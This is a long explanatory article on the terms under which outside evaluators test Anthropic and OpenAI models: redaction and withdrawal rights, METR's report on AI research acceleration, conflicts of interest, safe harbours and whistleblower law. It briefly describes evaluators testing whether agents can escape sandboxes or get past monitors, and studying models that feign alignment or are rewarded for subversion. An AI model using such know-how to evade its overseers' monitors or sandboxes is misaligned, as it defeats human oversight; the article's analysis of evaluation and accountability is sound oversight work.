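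A clause that lets the developer withdraw before publication allows it to block all the findings, but not to remove individual sentences. In the version Charnock and colleagues describe, the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the assessment. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which would have let them leave without the public knowing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed in, but readers cannot tell whether another company left.

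Silent withdrawals can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments, four of which uncover serious problems, and developers silently withdraw three of those four. Readers see seven reports, only one of which describes a serious problem. They might conclude that about 14% of assessments find something serious, when the true figure is 40%. If the evaluators could announce the withdrawals, readers would know that three assessments had ended without a report.

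With a public withdrawal, the developer also loses any praise in the report. A developer with a broad right to redact can keep the praise and remove the evidence for the criticism, which may mislead readers more than a withdrawal would. Charnock and colleagues think a withdrawal clause could persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would prefer a guarantee that developers cannot block publication.

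### The October negotiations

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October in its talks with some evaluators.

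Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

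Both answers leave room for a good deal of control by the developer. A new evaluator at Anthropic must work under a veto before it can earn more freedom, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting the company early on. At OpenAI, much depends on what counts as confidential. The Indian Express also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, of a kind AI developers already use with some evaluators. It bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator under such a contract could have full control of its conclusions and still be unable to show readers why it reached them.

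The negotiators discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring those evaluators from working at two developers at once, to keep them from taking trade secrets to competitors. But the fear of leaks does not justify letting a developer control evaluators' conclusions. An evaluator who wanted to pass a training method to a rival could do so in conversation, whatever the public report contained. A developer can keep secrets out of the report by redacting specific details.

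In its own proposal on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Developers could still redact, but readers would know they had. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had already signed a public letter in which evaluators set out minimum conditions, among them independent control of findings.

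Anthropic announced employee-level access for METR and gave up any veto over what the team publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

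CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* gives customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of the categories of information that Anthropic may redact. METR cannot normally see any of these, so Anthropic would seldom have anything to redact if the list ended there. But Anthropic also wrote that it cannot publish everything about its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as the computing power it uses and how it trains its models. If computing power and training methods are also on the list, Anthropic could remove much of the evidence about how quickly its models are improving.

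### What each agreement allows

These terms are still more generous than those evaluators had a year earlier. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, that evaluators who tested a model before its release needed OpenAI's approval to publish the results (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). OpenAI published agreed excerpts in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and had the final say over their content. Evaluators who ran their own tests after a model's release could publish without approval.

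The table compares the terms of 2026. It includes METR's November report on Anthropic, which had terms of its own.

| Engagement | Can the developer stop publication? | What can the developer remove? | What can the evaluator tell readers about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies had a silent exit option, but did not have to approve the final report | Nonpublic evidence | METR summarised the redactions but did not mark every removal |
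| OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation | No general veto reported | Any nonpublic information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms | How significant the redactions are |
| Anthropic, narrow investigations (SecureBio) | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Anything, in effect | Not specified |
| Anthropic, wider information | No | Information covered by its right to redact | Evaluators can publicly challenge redactions |
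| Anthropic, employee-level access (METR) | No | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Whether METR thinks the redactions were justified |
| Anthropic, November report on AI research (METR) | No general veto reported | Anything in the report | What access METR had, that redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | No general veto reported | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
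| OpenAI, Transluce | Yes, for results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Other redaction terms not specified | Which access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

The companies exercised most of their control over the *Frontier Risk Report* before METR finished writing it. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave each company a private report on its models, and the company could then approve the use of nonpublic evidence. METR could publish the final text without approval, but it had already agreed with the companies on much of what the text could contain. METR acknowledges that the process removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text or a qualification in its summary of the redactions. Readers therefore cannot judge how much these omissions matter.

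OpenAI had a very broad right to redact the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood still published a detailed account of their methods, their evidence and the limits on their access. But much of this depended on OpenAI's restraint. The attack was already public and had damaged another company, so heavy redaction would have attracted a lot of attention. A developer might use the same right more freely on a problem nobody outside the company knew about.

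Apollo will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, one on whether training rewards subversion and the other on tests, internal use and detection. In the summary of its terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI "may request" redactions, which could mean that Apollo can refuse them. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will be able to limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions. OpenAI therefore probably makes the final decision about which evidence is published, and Apollo about which conclusions. The attestation rule also limits what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees.

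Transluce's terms have a larger gap because, according to Mowshowitz, it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the company's most capable ones. If Transluce found that OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on released models but failed on a newer internal one, it could tell OpenAI about the failure but could not publish it.

Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns, but its main readers are OpenAI's researchers. This makes sense for a team hired to help debug training runs, and the public should expect less from it.

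Developers can influence a report without using any of these rights. METR wrote that its need for good relationships with companies affected the design of the *Frontier Risk Report*, including the silent exit option. It also set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases chose not to make an unflattering claim. METR and Redwood also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report.

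The evaluators deserve credit for disclosing this. Their reasoning may even have been right, since a slightly gentler report is worth more than no investigation. But readers cannot tell how much gentler the report was. A better redaction clause would not help, because the evaluators never wrote down the missing criticism.

### METR's report on the speed of AI research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much AI was contributing, and whether anything was likely to slow the process. If AI helps a company build better AI, which then speeds up the next round of research, people may have much less time to make each new model safe.

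The team analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Its evidence, as METR describes it in passages quoted by Mowshowitz, included:

- test scores for unreleased models;
- records of training compute and of improvements in algorithms;
- the amount of code that staff and AI agents produced, and what Anthropic spent on running the agents;
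- internal surveys of how much AI had speeded up each team's work;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of subjects agreed in advance that excluded particularly sensitive ones.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration met the team frequently and helped with the analysis. METR received most of what it requested, but in a few cases Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share.

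METR's best-known result comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks used to compare models. Anthropic combines many benchmark results into a single score, its own version of an index developed by the research group Epoch AI. METR found that this score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The team was more cautious in its overall judgement. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The wider range is sensible because a statistical interval for benchmark scores does not cover every reason the scores might be a poor measure of ability.

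It is much harder to establish why progress accelerated. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found such reports hard to interpret. If staff were really 12 times as productive at everything that limits progress, the models would probably be improving far more than twice as fast.

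METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Team members also disagreed about some of the conclusions.

Anthropic received a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public version omits the analysis of several possible bottlenecks and some of the key findings behind METR's conclusions about risk. METR also replaced the detailed description of the data with a summary. The redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

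According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had the right to redact anything in the report in exchange for giving access. METR could respond only by disclosing what it had been able to see, that redactions existed, and whether its findings depended on them. METR disclosed all of this, so readers know that its conclusions about risk depend partly on evidence they cannot see.

Outsiders can still examine the benchmark trend, but even that depends on Anthropic's private data. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of newer internal models make this much harder to argue. Outsiders cannot run those models, so they have to rely on Anthropic's measurements and METR's review of them.

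### Was Anthropic right to withhold the evidence?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the day the report came out. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic withheld exactly what was driving the acceleration because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

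McCandlish wrote that METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions and that he shared many of them. He believed Anthropic had made the right trade-off but said it was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. He also said the work was separate from the embedded evaluator programme and had begun well before it. The redactions therefore do not show how Anthropic will treat the six METR employees who now have employee-level access.

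His argument about danger is strong when it concerns methods. If Anthropic has found a way of using agents that makes research much faster, publishing the details could help every other developer do the same, and nobody could take the information back. A company that wants the industry to slow down therefore has a good reason to withhold those details.

The argument that publication could help rivals go faster is weaker for evidence about how large the acceleration is or whether it will continue. A competitor that learned a shortage of data was unlikely to slow Anthropic next year might invest more, but it still wouldn't know how to solve the problem. Commercial secrecy is a separate reason to withhold information, because it protects Anthropic even when publication would harm no one else. Anything that helps a rival go faster is also commercially sensitive, so readers cannot tell which reason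 led Anthropic to remove a particular passage.

However, readers most need the evidence on what caused the change, where METR was least certain. Someone who accepts the figure of 1.9 could still doubt that AI is responsible for most of it. Perhaps Anthropic hired better researchers or made a few discoveries it cannot repeat. METR looked at data on headcount, algorithms and individual contributions that could help test these explanations, but an outside expert who suspects a mistake cannot redo most of the analysis.

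The answer also affects Anthropic's obligations under its own policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the report and the Responsible Scaling Policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish, who defended withholding the evidence, has a large part in deciding whether it has, as Responsible Scaling Officer. These roles are awkward to combine, but there is little sign that Anthropic was trying to hide the result. It allowed METR to publish an alarming conclusion while the company was preparing for its initial public offering.

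A second group of experts could check the reasoning without exposing dangerous details by reading the full report under a confidentiality agreement and publishing an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR has done something similar for Anthropic's own reports. Anthropic shared the redacted and unredacted drafts of its first report on sabotage risk, and METR commented publicly on the redactions in its review (METR, 2025). Nobody has yet published a comparable check of METR's November report.

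Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full text and supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then judge the evidence without giving it to competitors, provided they kept it secret and had expert help. An agreement could also let redactions expire by requiring Anthropic to reconsider each one every six months, since a training method that gives the company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year.

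METR could also say how the hidden evidence changed its conclusion without revealing the evidence. For example, it might write that a redacted analysis raised its estimate of AI's contribution, and that without this analysis it would have been unsure whether AI was the main cause. Readers would still have to trust METR, but they would know how much the conclusion depended on that trust.

Anthropic was probably right to withhold the methods. It has a weaker case for removing most of the best evidence without arranging for anyone else to check it. Until someone checks that evidence, the November report is best treated as testimony from well-informed experts. Their conclusions deserve considerable weight, but outsiders can verify them only in part.

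The terms Anthropic announced in October might not have led to a much fuller report. If information about compute and training falls within the agreed categories, Anthropic could have made many of the same cuts. But METR would have been free to tell readers which cuts it thought were unjustified.

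## Who chooses, pays and protects evaluators

An evaluator who has the right to publish can still write a gentler report than the evidence supports, even if nobody at the developer asks for one, because the developer usually decides whether to invite that evaluator back. Suppose a monitor catches 17 of an evaluator's 20 attacks. The evaluator could write that the monitor caught 85% of attacks, or that an attacker would need about seven attempts on average to get past it. Both statements fit the results, but an evaluator who hopes to return next year may choose the first without noticing why.

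Letting developers choose their evaluators can distort the public record even if every evaluator is honest. The Indian Express points out that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. Suppose five organisations would rate a developer's safeguards at 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 because some are stricter than others. If the developer hires only the three most generous, readers see an average of 7 instead of 6. Funding the evaluators from another source would not correct this, because the developer would still choose them.

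### Why evaluators may go easy on a developer

The hope of repeat work also affects unpaid evaluators, because they need the developer's permission to do the research. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that its work with nonpublic models and its free computing power give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

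The most direct remedy is for an independent body to assign the evaluator for each assessment, so that evaluators cannot win their next contract by pleasing the developer. Researchers have tried this with auditors in other fields, but it is harder when there are few evaluators. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. These organisations also have different skills, so random assignment might send biologists to examine an agent monitor. If the body matched evaluators by skill, only two or three might qualify, and the developer would soon know who they were.

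A weaker version lets the developer choose the evaluator but gives someone else a veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can veto external reviewers of the company's risk reports. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for the evaluator who asks for the least. A long contract that the developer cannot cancel over an unwelcome report would also help.

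Payment adds a second pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that many assessors are small and can come to depend on one company's contracts. An organisation that gets half its income from a single developer may have to lay off staff if it loses that client. Donors or governments can pay instead, but donors may lose interest, and governments may want a say in what evaluators study. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluation needs "a viable business model". A compulsory levy on developers, distributed by a separate body, could provide steadier money, but it would require a new law.

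Koivula and Tlaie use the German inspection associations known as TÜV as their model. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. An association that insures what it inspects loses money when its inspectors miss a fault, whereas an AI evaluator on a fixed fee loses nothing, at least until the missed fault becomes public.

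Other business with the developer can matter more to an evaluator than the evaluation fee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie say it ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. Banning other business would remove this temptation, but it would also exclude most large consultancies, which, unlike small nonprofits, can supply dozens of people at short notice.

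Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest. One who used to work for the developer may own shares in it that they cannot yet sell, and would lose money if a damaging report lowered the share price. The evaluating organization can keep that person off the assessment, but a team of six would then be down to five and might lose the person who best knows where to look.

An evaluator may also want a job at the developer one day. A cooling-off period requires evaluators to wait before joining a company they have assessed. Charnock and colleagues would allow it to cover the company's competitors, which also helps protect trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues also want a waiting period for people moving from industry into auditing. However, few employers outside the frontier developers need evaluators' skills, so a strict rule could make people unwilling to become evaluators.

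Friendships between evaluators and developers' staff are the hardest ties to regulate. NPR reports that METR has worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and that some people on one METR project had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers. Working inside a developer gives evaluators many more chances to make friends there.

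Rotation replaces evaluators before they grow too close to the people they assess, but each newcomer has to learn the company's systems. If that takes two months, it uses a third of a six-month stay but only about 8% of a two-year stay. The longer stay also gives the evaluator more time to grow close to the staff. Rotation also needs a supply of replacements, which a small organisation may not have.

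Disclosing ties to a developer is much less demanding than excluding everyone who has them. American audit firms must describe in writing any relationship that might reasonably bear on their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards. Charnock and colleagues expect proportionate disclosure to be especially important in AI because exclusion would leave too few experts. Disclosure lets readers be more sceptical of a report, though they cannot tell how much a friendship changed it.

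It makes sense to be stricter about evaluators' financial ties than about their personal acquaintances. An evaluator can sell shares and a consultancy can decline a sales contract, but ruling people out because of whom they know could exclude those with ten years of experience in the field, who are hard to replace quickly.

### Where the money comes from

METR relies on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, so it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

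On 14 August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That makes it much less vulnerable than most evaluators, because a developer that disliked a METR report could not threaten its staff's salaries. The developer could still withdraw access to its models and the large number of free tokens (the units in which companies measure and charge for model use) that METR uses for its research.

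According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, while the nonprofits with which Anthropic was discussing pilots would use their own funds. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Anthropic describes the partnership's first product as an offering that puts Claude Code, its coding agent, at the centre of how large companies develop software.

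This creates a conflict of interest for Faculty, because other parts of Accenture sell Claude Code. The monitoring flaw METR found in March concerned agent activity that Anthropic's systems failed to label as Claude Code. If Faculty found a worse problem in Claude Code itself, publishing it could hurt the product. When NPR asked about the arrangement, Accenture referred it to the two companies' press releases, which did not mention the potential conflict.

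Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it believes evaluation should grow into an established industry like others. It refuses payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most obvious incentives to favour a developer, but an evaluator still has a reason to please a developer that might hire it again.

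Goodfire has an even closer relationship with OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's owners could gain a lot if OpenAI returned with a better offer, which is a reason to read the company's public findings carefully. The private findings are less of a worry, because flattering results would be useless to the OpenAI researchers who rely on them.

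| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | Other ties |
|---|---|---|
| METR: Anthropic and OpenAI | Donors, with a little public money | Free tokens, dependence on access, and some personal relationships |
| Faculty (Accenture): Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group |
| Apollo Research: OpenAI | Apollo's usual policy is to charge the company it assesses | Apollo refuses other grants and investments from such companies |
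| Goodfire: OpenAI | Not specified | OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |

METR has the strongest financial position of the four, but most evaluators could not copy it, because dozens of organisations cannot each count on raising $71 million from donors. If developers pay for some of the work, they should at least pay in advance and owe the full fee whatever the evaluator concludes.

### The evaluators' conditions and Anthropic's choice of Accenture

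The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for them. As Charnock and colleagues summarise these, evaluators should:

- keep full editorial control of their reports;
- disclose and manage conflicts of interest;
- avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess;
- accept no payment or other reward that depends on the outcome.

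In their public letter in September, evaluators also called for broad access and protection from retaliation. Tom's Guide noted that Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture conflicts with the condition on commercial ties.

Anthropic published its own criteria for evaluators in October. It wants them to have deep expertise, including an understanding of how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. According to Clubic, it also requires independence, meaning that evaluators own no shares in Anthropic and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The other two criteria are access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish.

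Accenture could plausibly pass this test of independence. Its revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even $200 million from a single client would be about 0.3% of the total. By that measure, it depends on Anthropic far less than a small nonprofit with one large contract would. Accenture can also hire and train people on a scale that no nonprofit evaluator can match.

Financial dependence is too narrow a test. Accenture would survive the loss of Anthropic's business, but it earns more if companies trust Claude enough to build their software with it. The forum's condition covers this conflict, unlike Anthropic's. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report". Outsiders will find it hard to trust a favourable report from Faculty while its parent company, Accenture, sells the product.

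The forum's members also have interests at stake. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which has an agreement with OpenAI. A rule against commercial ties would exclude large firms that compete with nonprofits for such work. The rule is still sensible, and the Enron case is a good argument for it, but developers have some reason to ask whether nonprofits alone could do all the work.

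As a compromise, Anthropic could use Faculty for extra capacity and have METR, or another evaluator with no stake in sales, check any conclusion that could affect sales. Anthropic and Accenture could also publish the value of the evaluation contract and make sure no one on the evaluation team earns a bonus from selling Claude. These steps would not make Faculty as independent as METR, but readers would know which findings needed a second opinion.

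A shared standard helps only if evaluators can hold developers to it. Several organisations have adopted the forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about how an evaluation was done and who had conflicts of interest. SecureBio, which follows principles that expand on AEF-1, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, although AEF-1 describes at least 20 as often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then received only four days.

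The standard let readers learn that SecureBio had too little time, but it did not get SecureBio more time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to the companies having "all the bargaining power". An evaluator could refuse such terms, but the developer can usually release the model anyway. A refusal puts more pressure on the developer if other qualified evaluators refuse too, so evaluators have good reason to agree on minimum conditions in advance.

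### Confidentiality, safe harbours and court orders

An embedded evaluator normally signs a confidentiality agreement before seeing anything. The agreement limits what the evaluator may repeat, copy or keep, often for long after the assessment ends. The evaluator's employer needs its own system for honoring the agreement. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to visible only to a small group inside METR. METR applies these levels to information about its funding and its relationships with AI companies, as well as to technical secrets.

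Confidentiality agreements protect the developer, but the evaluator needs protection too, because the work can look like an attack. Suppose an evaluator has permission to test whether an agent can escape its sandbox. The evaluator finds a way out, follows it to see how far it goes, and reaches a server that holds customer data. A friendly developer would thank the evaluator for the discovery, but an angry one could argue that the evaluator had no permission to enter the server.

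A contractual safe harbour is the developer's promise not to take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. In the case above, it could require an evaluator who reaches an unexpected system to stop, copy nothing and report it within an hour, and protect anyone who does so. Charnock and colleagues also want the safe harbour to cover reporting findings through the agreed process. Otherwise, a developer that cannot sue over a test might still sue over how the evaluator described the result.

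The idea of a safe harbour for evaluators comes from computer security, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends that organisations promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith. Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* later introduced an open letter in which AI researchers urged companies to give legal and technical protection to good-faith researchers studying their models. Outside researchers need technical protection because a company can suspend their accounts if their tests look like misuse. Embedded evaluators face a similar risk because the developer can cancel their door badges.

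In a safe harbour, the developer can promise not to sue the evaluator, but it cannot make that promise for a supplier whose systems the evaluator disrupts, or for a public prosecutor. A safe harbour also does not stop the developer from ending the assessment early. A contract could address this by requiring notice and a written reason that the evaluator may publish. Brundage and colleagues would make safe harbours conditional on auditors following good practice, and warn against leaving nobody liable for harm. That seems right, because a clause meant for honest testing should not protect an evaluator who carelessly leaks model weights.

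Courts and government agencies can demand records whatever the contract's terms, as happened to Capital One. Evaluators' records include drafts, interview notes and copies of messages. In early October, Tom's Guide reported that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies. In such an investigation, an agency could want to see an evaluator's notes as well as the developer's files.

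Legal demands for an evaluator's records are a particular danger for employees who spoke in confidence. An evaluator can promise not to tell the company what an engineer said, but cannot promise to defy a court. If the notes identify the engineer, a lawsuit could reveal the name to the employer years later. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping names separate from notes and deleting what they no longer need on a regular schedule. They have to stop deleting once they expect a legal demand for the records.

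Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on how to handle a demand for records. The evaluator would tell the developer about the demand, if the law allows it, and either could then ask the court for a protective order, which restricts who may read the records. This protects trade secrets reasonably well. It is less useful to a worried engineer, because the developer is often a party to the case and its lawyers may be allowed to read the records. Evaluators should explain this to employees before an interview, even if some then say less.

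### Whistleblower laws written for employees

An evaluator may want to tell the authorities about a danger that the agreed procedure has failed to resolve. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people from their own employer, so they help an engineer at the developer but not an evaluator who works for METR or Accenture.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, has this gap because it protects only "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous channel for reporting concerns, and share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

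An embedded evaluator may do the same work as the developer's employees without being one. On an ordinary reading of SB 53's definition of the employees it protects, the evaluator would have no remedy under the law if the developer removed them from the building for writing to the attorney general. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had a wider definition that counted contractors and unpaid advisers who helped to assess risks as employees.

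The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, would cover independent contractors as well as employees. That would help a specialist whom a developer hires directly, but it might not help a METR researcher, who is employed by METR and has no personal contract to work for the developer. A bill meant to protect embedded evaluators should name them, or cover anyone who learns of a danger through work on the developer's premises or systems.

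An older federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, gives evaluators partial protection. Under the act, individuals, whether or not they are employees, are not liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But much of what worries evaluators is lawful. If a company skips a safety test that no law requires, the evaluator has no violation to report. The act also does not require the developer to keep giving the evaluator access.

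Contracts can fill much of this gap without waiting for legislators. Charnock and colleagues want agreements to protect evaluators from retaliation and to make an exception to confidentiality for reports to the authorities. They acknowledge that the limits of this exception would be hard to draw and that it could expose developers to more legal claims. An agreement could begin with an exception that covers only imminent danger. This would protect evaluators better than leaving them to guess whether a court would count them as employees.

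### What the law requires of outside assessment

NPR reported in late September that no law required outside evaluation. That is broadly true for model testing, but Illinois requires developers to hire an outside auditor for a different purpose. The table compares the main legal rules.

| Rules | What the developer must do | Access for evaluators | Who receives their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Have qualified outside evaluators test its models, with some exceptions | Appropriate access to the model, but no right to work inside the company | The EU's AI Office, through the developer's own report |
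| Illinois SB 315 | Describe its use of third parties, and hire one each year to audit its compliance with the law | The audit clause sets no level of access | The audit clause names no recipient |
| California SB 53 | Describe its use of third parties, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new frontier model | None | None |

The European code is voluntary and sets out one way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it can do without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they have searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal because the field is so small. When evaluators produce a report, signatories must include it in what they send the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows.

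Illinois comes closest to a mandate. Auditors there must check whether a large frontier developer has followed the law, which requires it to publish a framework describing how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. An auditor can hardly do this without seeing some internal records, but checking whether a company has a safety process is different from attacking a monitor to see whether it works.

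SB 53 mainly helps people who read developers' disclosures. A developer that used no outside evaluators has to disclose that, and customers or journalists can then ask why. Evaluators can't rely on the law when they negotiate access.

Kokotajlo told NPR that legal mandates are needed to change the balance of power, and that they should specify how extensive evaluations must be. Mandates should also settle who picks the evaluator. Illinois requires a developer to "retain" its auditor, which in ordinary usage means the developer chooses and pays. Such a law would guarantee demand for evaluators, but each one would still have to please a developer to get work.

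Fathom has promoted legislation for independent verification organisations that would check AI companies' work. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Even if developers went on paying, an auditor would risk more by being too lenient than by displeasing one developer, because losing accreditation would mean losing every client instead of one. The threat would be weaker at first, because a regulator with only three or four qualified auditors would be reluctant to remove one.

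## What developers did with evaluators' findings

Anthropic and OpenAI have each acted on some of what METR told them, usually by rewriting a document, improving a test or fixing software. METR took part in every case with a detailed public record. In some cases METR only read documents and asked questions, while in others its staff worked inside the company. It has generally been harder for outsiders to check what the developer did afterwards in cases where METR had deeper access.

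### Seventeen recommendations to OpenAI

METR had the least access when it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. OpenAI planned to release the model's weights for anyone to download. People who have the weights can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and whether it would reach the level called "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks.

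OpenAI showed METR an early draft of its paper on the experiments, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial on another model, according to METR (2025). METR and other reviewers then questioned the researchers in a meeting. OpenAI wanted only recommendations relevant to catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent, and they went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

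OpenAI reported that it had adopted nine of the 17, which means it declined eight. METR's own count comes to eight adopted:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

The two counts may differ because METR classed one recommendation as only partly addressed. Either way, OpenAI gave priority to the six recommendations METR considered urgent. By METR's count, it implemented five of those six and three of the other 11.

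One of METR's urgent requests was for more checks on ProtocolQA, a biology test. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could affect whether OpenAI rated a model as "High". An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models performed, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version.

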